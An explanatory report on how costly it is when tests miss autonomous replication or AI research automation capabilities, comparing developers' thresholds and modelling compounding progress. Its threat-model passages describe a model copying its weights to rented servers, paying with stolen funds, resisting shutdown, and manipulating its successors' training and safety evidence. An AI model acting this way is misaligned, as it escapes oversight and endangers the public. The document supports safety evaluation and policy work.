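# The Cost of Missing Autonomous Replication and AI Research Automation Capabilities

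## What is a missed autonomy capability, and what makes it costly?

Companies that build the most advanced AI models test them for abilities that could cause great harm, including two that concern what a model can do without people. Autonomous replication is a model's ability to obtain computing power, use it to run copies of itself, and keep them running without human help. A model with this ability could copy its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a rented server, pay the rent with money it had earned or stolen online, and start another copy whenever a server shut down. AI research automation is the use of AI systems to design, build and improve AI systems. A model doing this work might take over a failing training experiment, find the bug, run a better version, and produce a training method that would have taken a team weeks to develop.

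Tests for these abilities can produce two kinds of error. A false negative, or miss, is a finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability it actually has. For example, a model might fail every time to set up a copy of itself on a cloud server because the test environment blocks the payment page. The testers would record that it cannot replicate, although it could on the open internet. A false positive, or false alarm, is a finding that a model has, or may have, a dangerous capability it lacks. For example, a model might solve a hard research problem only because the answer was in its training data, and the company might then restrict the model for months because of a skill it does not have.

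Results from other fields show that a test score can easily be too low or too high. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, includes a 60-question test of practical biology on which OpenAI treats 80% as the warning line. Astra scored 63% when its refusals to answer were counted as failures and 90% when they were counted as successes. Anyone reading only the raw score of 63% would have put the model safely below the line. Astra also scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI warned that this figure may be too high. In one task, the model could not exploit the flaw it had been given, so it used a different one it recalled from memory.

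### From test scores to a formal finding

Developers set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which their safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. No test can directly measure whether a model could replace a research department, so developers pick tests whose scores should rise as a model nears the threshold. Staff interpret the scores, and a designated body decides whether the model has reached the threshold.

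OpenAI gave Astra five tests of AI research ability. One used 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours to days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to fixing 32 of the bugs, which OpenAI noted was below its indicative threshold. Another test required Astra to speed up the training of a small language model on a single processor. Astra beat its predecessor, but OpenAI cautioned that success on such a small setup does not demonstrate the ability to design and run training at the largest scale. OpenAI had introduced this fairly new set of tests with an earlier model because one of the older tests was becoming saturated (models scored too high for it to measure further gains) and another turned out to contain problems that nobody could solve under the test conditions.

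Interpreting scores like these takes a good deal of judgement. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes a similar process, in which the company runs early warning evaluations with alert thresholds set slightly below the dangerous level. When a model reaches a threshold, experts assess how close it is to the dangerous level, and the company plans its response.

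Google also draws on its own experience to assess a model's AI research ability. It does not expect anyone to work much harder at AI research than it does, so if a model were speeding up that research, Google should see the effect in its progress. Tests for weapons risks, by contrast, have to be conservative, because an outsider who wants to build a weapon may work much harder to get help from a model than Google's testers did. The reasoning about AI research is sensible, but it assumes that staff can tell how much of their progress comes from the model. Google concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

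Anthropic relies even more on argument. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and Anthropic explains its reasoning in periodic Risk Reports. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, it combined task-based tests with notes on how it interpreted the threshold and an account of what had changed since the last report. Unusually, the policy also warns that once models can automate research, they may be doing much of the analysis behind the risk assessment, and Anthropic wants assessors to consider that a model may have manipulated that analysis.

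The company that wants to release the model also decides whether it is dangerous. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique from May 2026, objects that the system card for GPT-5.5, an earlier model, listed outside evaluators for every danger OpenAI tracked except self-improvement. It proposes that independent bodies decide whether a model is dangerous.

If Google finds that a model has reached none of the company's capability levels, it deems the risk acceptable for both further development and release. If the model has in fact reached one, nothing in the procedure prompts anyone to add the safeguards until someone reassesses the model.

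### The AI research thresholds of three developers

The wording of the thresholds matters, because a model can cross one company's line and stay below another's.

| Developer and level | What meets it | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: automated R&D | Models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost; or AI progress runs at double the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automation | Comprehensive logging of critical AI development work, ambitious security projects, systematic checks of the model's goals and behaviour, external review |
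| OpenAI: High | The model's effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Security controls at the company's High standard |
| OpenAI: Critical | Fully automated AI research: either a superhuman research-scientist agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
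| Google: acceleration level 1 | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Substantially stronger security for the model's weights |
| Google: automation level 1 | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost | Exceptional security, which Google says the whole industry must adopt |

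Anthropic's substitution test, OpenAI's superhuman agent and Google's automation level concern what a model could do, so a developer could in principle detect such an ability before it had any effect. Google's acceleration level and OpenAI's "fifth of the time" criterion concern what has already happened to the pace of progress, and OpenAI labels its version a lagging indicator. Anthropic's doubling criterion falls between the two groups because the company will count a doubled rate that it only expects.

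Anthropic explains in a footnote what a doubled rate of progress means. It measures progress by "effective" scale, the computing power that goes into a model multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. In its example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate fits two such years of progress into one, so effective scale grows 9 × 9 = 81 times.

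The threshold is harder to meet than the word "double" suggests. If computing power still only triples over the year, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic gains in one. Anthropic also distinguishes this rate of progress from labour uplift, which is how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it. Even if researchers worked twice as fast, progress could fall well short of doubling, because doubling research inputs does not necessarily double the output.

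Anthropic's threshold also requires the new rate to be double what the company would expect without much help from AI, and double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. It must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the change, so that the trend looks likely to cause further acceleration. OpenAI's criterion for pace is higher, at five times the 2024 speed. A company whose progress had tripled in speed through automation would probably have crossed Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's Critical one.

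These policies give autonomous replication less weight. OpenAI defines "autonomous replication and adaptation" as the ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm. It lists this as a research category, with no High or Critical level, because it says its account of how the harm would occur is not yet mature. Google sets no level for replication either. Its closest equivalent is a lower level for stealth and situational awareness, and it notes that its security measures also guard against a model copying itself out of the company's systems. A company could therefore miss this capability without ever making a false finding about it, and might have to do very little even after a correct test result.

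The companies' most recent published findings on AI research differ:

- **OpenAI.** In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, none of the three models reached High. With OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, that changed: GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold and its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol does not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, gives the company credit for admitting it, and doubts that the extra monitoring and alignment checks would suffice if it mattered most.
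- **Google.** The October 2026 model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both the acceleration and the automation level as not reached, according to the forecasting site FutureSearch.
- **Anthropic.** In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from late summer 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from automated AI research as low and judged the model "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". This was one of several findings the company made on the question that year.

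OpenAI's earlier assessments may have been correct even though it later changed its position, because GPT-6.2 Astra is newer than the model it tested in September. But the two system cards were published less than eleven weeks apart. OpenAI also describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model at this level that it has released externally, so an internal model may have reached that level sooner.

### Counting the cost

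A miss is not costly merely because it is wrong. Its cost is the difference between what happens after the miss and what would have happened after a correct finding:

*cost of a miss = losses after the miss − losses after a correct finding*

Losses here include harm to the public and the expense of safeguards and delay. A correct finding also leads to some of that expense, so the formula gives the net loss from a miss. That loss is zero if a correct finding would have changed nothing, no matter how dangerous the model was.

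Such a case could have arisen in July 2026, if OpenAI was wrong and GPT-5.6 Sol did reach High in self-improvement. The safeguard OpenAI attaches to that level is a set of security controls. OpenAI was already treating Sol as High in cybersecurity and biology, and each of those ratings calls for the same controls, so the miss would have changed almost nothing in the formal requirements. It could still have left OpenAI less prepared, since the company intends High as the point by which it has made real progress on the safety research and security that Critical will demand. A miss at Critical would be more serious, because the correct finding would have halted development.

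The harm from missing a capability also depends on what other companies do. Google writes that certain safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them, and Anthropic will not commit to following its own recommendations for the industry if competitors do not. If rivals are about to reach the same capability and would ignore a warning, a correct finding at one company prevents less harm, so missing it matters less. It matters more if the finding would have led governments or competitors to act. Testing the model cannot show how they would have responded.

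The cost of a miss also depends on how the harm grows until someone corrects the mistake. A bounded cost has a limit. For example, a model might copy itself to a few dozen rented servers and run petty frauds, but the victims' losses would stop growing once the hosting companies closed the accounts. A cost compounds when each increase speeds up later increases. This could happen if a company wrongly concluded that its model could not do AI research and let it work on the next model under light supervision. The next model would arrive sooner and be a better researcher, so the one after it would arrive sooner still. By the time anyone noticed, the company would have several models to worry about, and the latest would be much more capable than the one it misjudged. A cost can also rise steadily without compounding, as rent does, so showing that delay increases the cost does not show that the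 cost compounds.

All three developers give reasons to expect the effects of a missed AI research capability to compound. Anthropic fears that faster AI research could by itself make every other danger on its list develop very quickly. OpenAI describes a point at which new capabilities and risks emerge too fast for its current oversight to identify them. The effects could also compound by weakening oversight. Anthropic observes that models widely used inside an AI company could have the opportunity to manipulate both how their successors are trained and the evidence about whether those successors are safe. The companies wrote these arguments to justify thresholds, and they describe what could happen rather than measured growth.

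A false alarm seems less harmful. The developer pays for security it did not need and may delay a release, but the expense ends when better evidence clears the model. The claim to be tested is that the harm from a miss compounds, while a false alarm harms mainly the developer. If so, a developer should accept many false alarms to avoid one miss.

Both halves of this argument are uncertain. AI research needs computing power and experiments as well as researchers, and a shortage of either could slow or stop the compounding. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. If so, a pause prompted by a false alarm would harm the public too.

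## How could a missed AI research capability speed up later capabilities?

If a company underestimates a model's ability to do research, the effects could compound through software, meaning everything in an AI system apart from the hardware. Staff give the model research tasks because it is useful. Its work produces cleaner data, training methods that need less computing power, and code that lets the same chips run more copies of a model. The company uses these improvements to build its next model, which is a better researcher and takes over more of the work.

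A loop like this doesn't necessarily speed up. Each turn adds research capacity but also uses up easy ideas, so later gains take more work. For example, AI researchers have already removed duplicated text from their training data and corrected the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from, and they can't make those gains again. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites both as examples of easy gains.

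In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson illustrate how these two effects compete with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month on a fixed stock of chips. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress continues but slows down.

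Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. The pair finish in a month and a half, and if the number of papers needed keeps growing at that rate, each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. In theory, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months, although physical limits would slow progress at some point. The dividing line between speeding up and slowing down is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last. The workforce has doubled too, so every doubling takes two months.

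### The growth equation

Economists describe the same race with an equation that dates from 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey the ways of fitting it to data:

*g = c · E^λ · A^(−β)*

- **A** is the quality of the software, which one can measure by how much a given amount of computing power achieves with it.
- **g** is the growth rate of A, the proportion by which it grows in a given time.
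- **E** is research effort, such as the number of researchers at work.
- **λ** (lambda) is the benefit of extra effort at any one time. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. It is usually lower, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work.
- **β** (beta) is how fast ideas get harder to find. The higher it is, the more each gain slows down the next.
- **c** is a constant that sets the scale.

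While people do the research, E depends on how many of them a company can hire. When AI does it on a fixed stock of chips, E depends on A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Effort is then proportional to software quality, or E = kA, where k is another constant. Putting that into the equation gives:

*g = c · (kA)^λ · A^(−β) = c · k^λ · A^(λ−β)*

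Whether growth speeds up depends on the returns ratio, λ/β. If the ratio is above 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If it is exactly 1, the exponent is zero and the growth rate stays the same, so the software improves like savings at a fixed rate of interest. If it is below 1, the growth rate falls toward zero. In the imaginary company, if λ is 1, the ratio is about 0.63 in the case that slows down and about 1.7 in the case that speeds up.

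The returns ratio is also the number of times software quality doubles when the total research done so far doubles once.

A ratio above 1 does not by itself mean that progress will accelerate quickly. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation from the research group Epoch AI, uses a λ of 0.4 and a β of 0.32, a ratio of 1.25. With those values, the exponent in the loop is 0.08, and each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by less than 6%. The software would have to become nearly 6,000 times better before progress ran twice as fast. If software quality initially doubled about every six months, as Forethought estimated for AI software in 2025, that would take around four and a half years. If λ were 1 and β were 0.8, the ratio would still be 1.25, but progress would reach double speed in under two years. The time available to correct a miss therefore depends on the size of λ and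 β as well as their ratio, but most published work estimates only the ratio.

### Estimates of the returns ratio

Researchers can estimate the returns ratio before AI takes over the research by studying what human researchers have achieved. If software improved at a steady rate while the number of researchers grew, the extra effort must have offset the growing difficulty. In that case, λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of software, so the returns ratio is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. Forethought applies this method to algorithms in general. Algorithmic efficiency rose by about 28% a year in the median case, and the number of American programmers and computer science graduates rose by about 7% a year, so the ratio is about 4. Forethought advises treating that figure with particular caution.

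Erdil and colleagues use more careful statistical methods. For computer chess, they tracked how much less computing power the program Stockfish needed each year to play equally well and estimated a ratio of about 0.83. Epoch AI estimated 1.4 for image recognition, measuring effort by the number of researchers in the field. Forethought also quotes Epoch AI's central estimates of 1.6 for game-playing systems that learn from less data, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

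These figures are uncertain. Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of research effort explains past progress significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. A measure can also omit other inputs, such as computing power. If growth in computing power drove the progress but was attributed to researchers, the ratio would be too high for a company with a fixed supply of chips.

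Newer estimates deal more directly with language models. Tadepalli compares a new estimate with several others, including those in two 2025 papers, by Davidson and Houlden and by Ho and Whitfill.

| Source | What it covers | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Epoch AI, quoted by Forethought | Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
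| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Forethought | AI software, all improvements | none | 1–4 |
| Forethought | The same, with hardware fixed | none | 0.5–2 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values both above and below 1. Forethought's range of 1 to 4 also rests on judgement. Forethought started from the measured ratios and raised them by up to a factor of two for improvements made after a model's main training, and by up to a factor of two again for new abilities that efficiency figures miss. It then lowered the result because growing computing power may have driven some of the past progress. Each adjustment is large enough to change whether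 the estimate implies that progress accelerates or fades.

Tadepalli calculated the figure by dividing the growth rate of AI software efficiency by the growth rate of staff at the leading companies. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, measured mainly by the falling cost of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. Staff numbers grew about 2.4-fold a year. On these figures, doubling the research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, only slightly more than the doubling needed to keep progress steady.

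Tadepalli also rejects the equation's assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. No number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than one of the field's leading researchers. In Tadepalli's model, AI must become more efficient at the research tasks it can already do and, at the same time, become able to do a growing share of all research tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people slow the research as a whole. If AI becomes able to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the company spreads the same chips across more tasks and gains no extra workforce.

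Tadepalli measures capability using time horizons from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. Since 2023, the time horizon of the best models has doubled about every 131 days. Based on how METR's tasks vary in length, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The resulting returns on capability are 3.45, well above the 1 that acceleration requires, although the range runs from 0.60 to 8.22. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations that varied the uncertain inputs. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs and Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments.

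Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. Tests for AI research automation mostly measure what a model can do, so a developer could measure capability correctly and still not know whether the loop would accelerate. It would also need to know how fast its software was becoming more efficient to run, which Tadepalli identifies as by far the largest source of uncertainty.

The equation also assumes that AI does all the research, which it does not yet do. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) allow for a mixture of people and AI. They multiply the returns ratio by how much more capable models become when software efficiency rises, and by how much research effort rises when models become more capable. Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1. If doubling software efficiency raised research effort by only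 half a doubling (about 41%), the returns ratio would have to be above 2.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop of AI speeding up AI research would sustain itself if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of overall model ability, made that research at least 15% more productive. A rough calculation from the speed-ups engineers report gives about 9% per point since coding agents came into use. The effect appears to be growing, and Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

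If the feedback loop had about three-fifths of the strength needed to sustain itself, each gain would lead to another three-fifths as large, and the total would come to about two and a half times the original gain. Missing a capability at that stage could have serious consequences, but the feedback would have a limit. The consequences would be worse once the loop could sustain itself, and the developer might not know when that happened.

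### A steady speed-up and a growing one

Suppose a company believes its models are improving at the old pace when they are improving twice as fast. After 12 months, the models have made progress that would have taken 24 months at the old pace, so the company underestimates their progress by 12 months. After 18 months, it underestimates their progress by 18 months. The error grows by one month every month.

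Now suppose that progress starts at the old pace but its speed doubles every six months. The total after *t* months is the sum of all the speeds along the way:

*progress = (6 / ln 2) × (2^(t/6) − 1)*

This comes to about 26 months' worth of progress after 12 months and 61 after 18.

| Time since the miss | Steady double speed: progress (error) | Speed doubling every six months: progress (error) |
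|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 months (6) | 9 months (3) |
| 12 months | 24 months (12) | 26 months (14) |
| 18 months | 36 months (18) | 61 months (43) |
| 24 months | 48 months (24) | 130 months (106) |

The growing speed-up causes a smaller error than the steady one at first. After six months, a company would be about three months further ahead than it thought, compared with six months under the steady speed-up. The growing speed-up's error becomes the larger of the two after nearly eleven months, and by the end of the second year it is more than four times as large.

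The steady case corresponds to a single jump in speed followed by a returns ratio of exactly 1. When the ratio is above 1, each doubling of speed takes less time than the last, so the growth equation eventually gives steeper growth than the right-hand column. When it is below 1, the initial advantage wears off, but this can take a while. Forethought considers a case where AI has just taken over all the research, software quality is doubling every month and the ratio is 0.7. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. The software still becomes about 30 times better in ten months, which would have taken two and a half years at a doubling time of six months. With a ratio of 3, the same improvement would take about ten weeks.

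A large enough jump in the speed of AI research can put capabilities far ahead of safeguards, even if AI systems never sustain a loop of improving their successors. Missing the capability behind that jump can therefore do most of its harm in the first year. If the gains do compound, the harm grows faster.

### Bringing other dangers forward

Anthropic's policy lists faster AI research as a danger, though it is not harmful in itself, partly because it could disrupt the balance of power between nations and partly because it could speed up the other dangers on the list. Those are help with making known chemical and biological weapons, help with inventing new ones, and sabotage by AI systems that have dangerous goals. Anthropic fears that all of them could "develop very quickly", so if it missed an AI system's ability to speed up research, its timetable for every other danger would also be wrong.

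Suppose one danger was 24 months away at the old pace and another was 60. If progress held steady at twice that pace, they would arrive after 12 and 30 months. If the pace instead doubled every six months, they would arrive after about 11 and a half and 18 months. The company had expected three years between them to learn from the first danger and prepare for the second, but in this last case it would get little more than six months.

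One company's progress can also speed up its competitors. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) discusses this under "Acceleration dynamics". Rivals could train their models on the outputs of Anthropic's models, which its terms forbid, or work out its methods from leaks and from studying its models. Anthropic's commercial success could also attract more investment and increase chip production. Rivals might then build equally dangerous systems without equivalent safeguards.

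Acceleration leaves less time to study models that are advanced enough to be informative but not yet dangerous, to improve safeguards, and for governments to respond. But Anthropic does not claim that acceleration is always bad. It might preserve the lead that democracies have over authoritarian states. It might also mean that highly advanced AI arrives while developers still use today's training methods, which Anthropic considers less likely to produce dangerous goals, and before chips are so plentiful that progress could speed up even more. None of these possible benefits requires the acceleration to go unnoticed, but the harms get worse if it does, because researchers and governments will not hurry when they do not know they have less time.

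The argument also assumes that a model that gets better at AI research gets better at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues describe a narrow acceleration in which models improve rapidly at writing and optimising code but not at tasks that are harder to check or for which data is scarce. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of AI researchers and policy experts. Some participants thought that a model able to automate AI research would obviously succeed in many other fields. Others thought that developers would first have to gather data for each field, or that the models would need to learn by slow trial and error. If the second group is right, a missed AI research capability would bring forward software-related dangers, such as cyberattacks and sabotage of a company's own code, much more than new biological weapons.

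An acceleration could also be short if AI can improve only part of the work. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of running a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues call these short accelerations growth spurts. A company that missed one would underestimate its progress for a time, but the error would stop growing once AI had finished improving the part it could.

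Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, traces much of the wider disagreement about AI risk to this question of speed. Some people expect full automation of AI research to lead to vastly superhuman AI within months, and to centuries' worth of new technology soon afterwards. Cotra describes many sceptics as expecting automated science to add modestly to the pace of progress, or only to keep it from falling. If the first group is right, noticing the capability a few months late could use up most of the time available to prepare, whereas if the sceptics are right, missing it would hardly change when other dangers arrived.

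### Would the loop run anyway?

A model speeds up the development of later models when people use it for research, and they may use it just as much after a test correctly identifies its capabilities as after a test misses them. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between research that AI could automate and research it has automated, since a company may keep employing people for work that a model could do. A capability that nobody uses does not help build the next model. If the acceleration comes from use, it seems wrong to blame it on the missed capability.

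Company practice supports this objection. Toner and colleagues found that frontier developers often use new models for their own research before releasing them. Anthropic reported in February that it had deployed Claude Opus 4.6 internally first and was using it widely in research and model training, though it judged the model far from able to automate research fully. The thresholds are high enough that a model can do a great deal of research without reaching them. Staff decide what work to give a model by seeing what it does well, without needing an official finding.

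A miss could even slow the loop down. If managers believed the finding and gave the model only simple tasks, the company would gain less from it than it could have. But people who use the model every day would likely notice that it is more capable than the official assessment indicated, so this effect would probably be small or brief.

A miss causes the acceleration only to the extent that the company would have slowed its research after a correct finding. None of the safeguards Anthropic plans at its threshold would stop the model from being used for research, so progress would be about as fast after a correct finding as after a miss, and the miss would cause little of the acceleration. At OpenAI's Critical level, a correct finding would halt development, so the miss would be responsible for everything the loop produced during the time development would have been halted.

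Even if missing a capability doesn't change the pace of progress, going without the safeguards that a correct finding would have brought does more harm as progress speeds up. If progress doubled in speed every six months, a company that began comprehensive logging 12 months late would have failed to log about 26 months' worth of development at the original pace. If it began 18 months late, the gap would be about 61 months' worth. The later models in that gap would also be the most capable and would have had the most influence over how the company trained their successors.

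People outside the company cannot see how it uses its models, so they also learn from its findings. Toner and colleagues warn that a large acceleration could happen in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate in the outside world. A published finding that a model had crossed the threshold would give governments and other developers a reason to act before then. If testing missed the capability, they would not have that reason, even if the miss changed nothing about how the company's own researchers worked.

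## How far do computing power and experiments limit the compounding?

The feedback loop described so far includes only researchers, but they also need computing power to test their ideas. AI researchers can rarely tell in advance whether a change to a training method will help, so they train one model with the change and one without it and compare the results. This ties up chips that their colleagues also want. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers need chips to find out which of their ideas work, and that the chips are useless without researchers to think of experiments worth running.

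Most research computing power already goes to experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power on experiments and 10% on final training runs, with similar proportions at Chinese companies.

Suppose a company has enough chips to test ten ideas a week, and AI helps its staff go from ten ideas a week to 100. If every idea still needs a full test, the company still gets only ten results, and its backlog grows by 90 ideas a week. Running the AI also takes chips, which leaves fewer for experiments. According to OpenAI, the share of its research computing power that went to running coding models for its own staff grew 100-fold in the first half of 2026.

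Faster researchers can make up for some of this. They can pick the ten most promising ideas out of the 100, design one experiment that answers two questions, or test every idea on a tiny model first. Whether the loop compounds depends on how far such ingenuity can substitute for more chips.

### Replacing chips with labour

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing power, σ is the percentage by which companies increase computing power per researcher. Labour and computing power are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Kwa (2026) compares substitutes to butter and margarine, and strong complements to left and right shoes.

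The usual formula combines labour L and computing power K into the research effort E that drives the growth equation:

*E = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ*

Here γ (gamma) is the weight of computing power. When σ is exactly 1, the formula turns into a simpler one, the Cobb-Douglas function:

*E = K^γ × L^(1−γ)*

In the Cobb-Douglas case, doubling labour always raises research effort by the same proportion, however short of chips the company is. If labour and chips are complements, each doubling of labour raises research effort by a smaller proportion than the last, and the total gain has an upper limit.

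If labour and computing power have equal weight, the number of chips stays fixed, and AI makes researchers ten times as fast, research effort in the Cobb-Douglas case rises by a factor of the square root of ten, or about 3.2. If the two are instead strong complements, with a σ of 0.2, effort rises by only 19%, and even a millionfold increase in labour would add almost nothing to that.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Research effort with 10× labour | With 100× labour | Ceiling |
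|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| 0.2 | 1.19× | 1.19× | 1.19× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 1.98× | 2× |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2× | 10× | none |
| 2 | 4.3× | 30× | none |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) applies this to a company whose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates whenever the returns ratio is above 1, as it does when researchers are the only input. If σ is exactly 1, the returns ratio multiplied by labour's weight must be above 1. With equal weights, the ratio must therefore be above 2, and the central estimates for computer vision and language models are all below that. Forethought counts fixed computing power as one of two major obstacles to an explosion.

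If σ is below 1, progress can accelerate without limit only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have produced such acceleration without AI.

### What company data show

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of the two, so its response to the change in prices would show how easily it could swap one for the other. They therefore compared computing power per employee with the ratio of wages to chip rental prices.

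They first counted raw computing power and estimated a σ of 2.58, which would make labour and chips easy substitutes. They then counted experiments at the scale of the company's best models, on the grounds that larger models need larger tests, and estimated a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make labour and experiments perfect complements.

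A hypothetical company shows how the same history can support both answers. The price of a calculation falls to a tenth of what it was, wages and staff numbers stay the same, and the company does 100 times as many calculations, both in its research and in training its best model. If we count calculations, a tenfold fall in price came with a 100-fold rise in use per researcher, so σ is 2. But an experiment at the scale of the best model now needs 100 times as many calculations at a tenth of the price each, so it costs ten times as much. The company runs the same number of these experiments per researcher despite the higher price, so σ is 0.

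If experiments have to match the best model, more efficient software doesn't ease the limit on computing power. Each experiment needs less computing power, but the same chips can also train a better model, which experiments then have to match, and the two effects cancel out. Extrapolating from smaller experiments could help more. If researchers can predict how a method will work at full scale from a test a thousandth of the size, the same chips can run 1,000 times as many useful tests. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, a fixed advantage of this kind gives only a one-off gain, so AI would have to keep improving at extrapolation for progress to keep accelerating.

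Whitfill and Wu don't choose between their estimates. They have better data for the estimate based on raw computing power. But adjusting for the size of the company's models completely changed the result, which should not have happened if raw computing power were the right measure.

The estimate based on experiments has a more basic weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of full-scale experiments stayed constant, and they warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio changed. The estimate for OpenAI that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts experiments at nine times final training rather than a third. Using a different ratio would not change σ as long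 as the ratio was constant, but estimates this far apart give little confidence that anyone knows how it changed over a decade.

The estimate based on raw computing power is also less secure than it looks. When Whitfill and Wu calculated chip prices differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which makes labour and chips weak complements, although they describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check they ran.

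A low σ alone wouldn't show that chips are the scarcer input today. Suppose σ is 0.5 but computing power has a weight of only a tenth, because the company has plenty of chips and too few researchers. A tenfold labour uplift would then raise research effort more than fivefold. But company budgets suggest a much higher weight. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries were only about a third of the cost of developing leading models.

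Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence on substitution inconclusive and propose that AI companies run their own experiments. A company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and measure how much progress each team makes. Since that would be expensive, the company could vary the amount of AI labour instead. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

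### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour uplift

In November 2026, new evidence came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Lorica (2026) summarises in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The assessment found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Faster growth in training computing power did not explain this, and the assessment tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

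Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers the labour uplift from the doubled pace of progress. If software supplies half of normal progress and training computing power keeps growing at its old pace, software must advance three times as fast to double overall progress, as in Anthropic's example of a doubled year. If software supplies two-thirds, it must advance two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it.

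To convert the software speed-up into a labour uplift, Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights, in which software progress rises with the square root of labour. Under that assumption, the labour uplift is the square of the software speed-up, or about 4 to 9 times.

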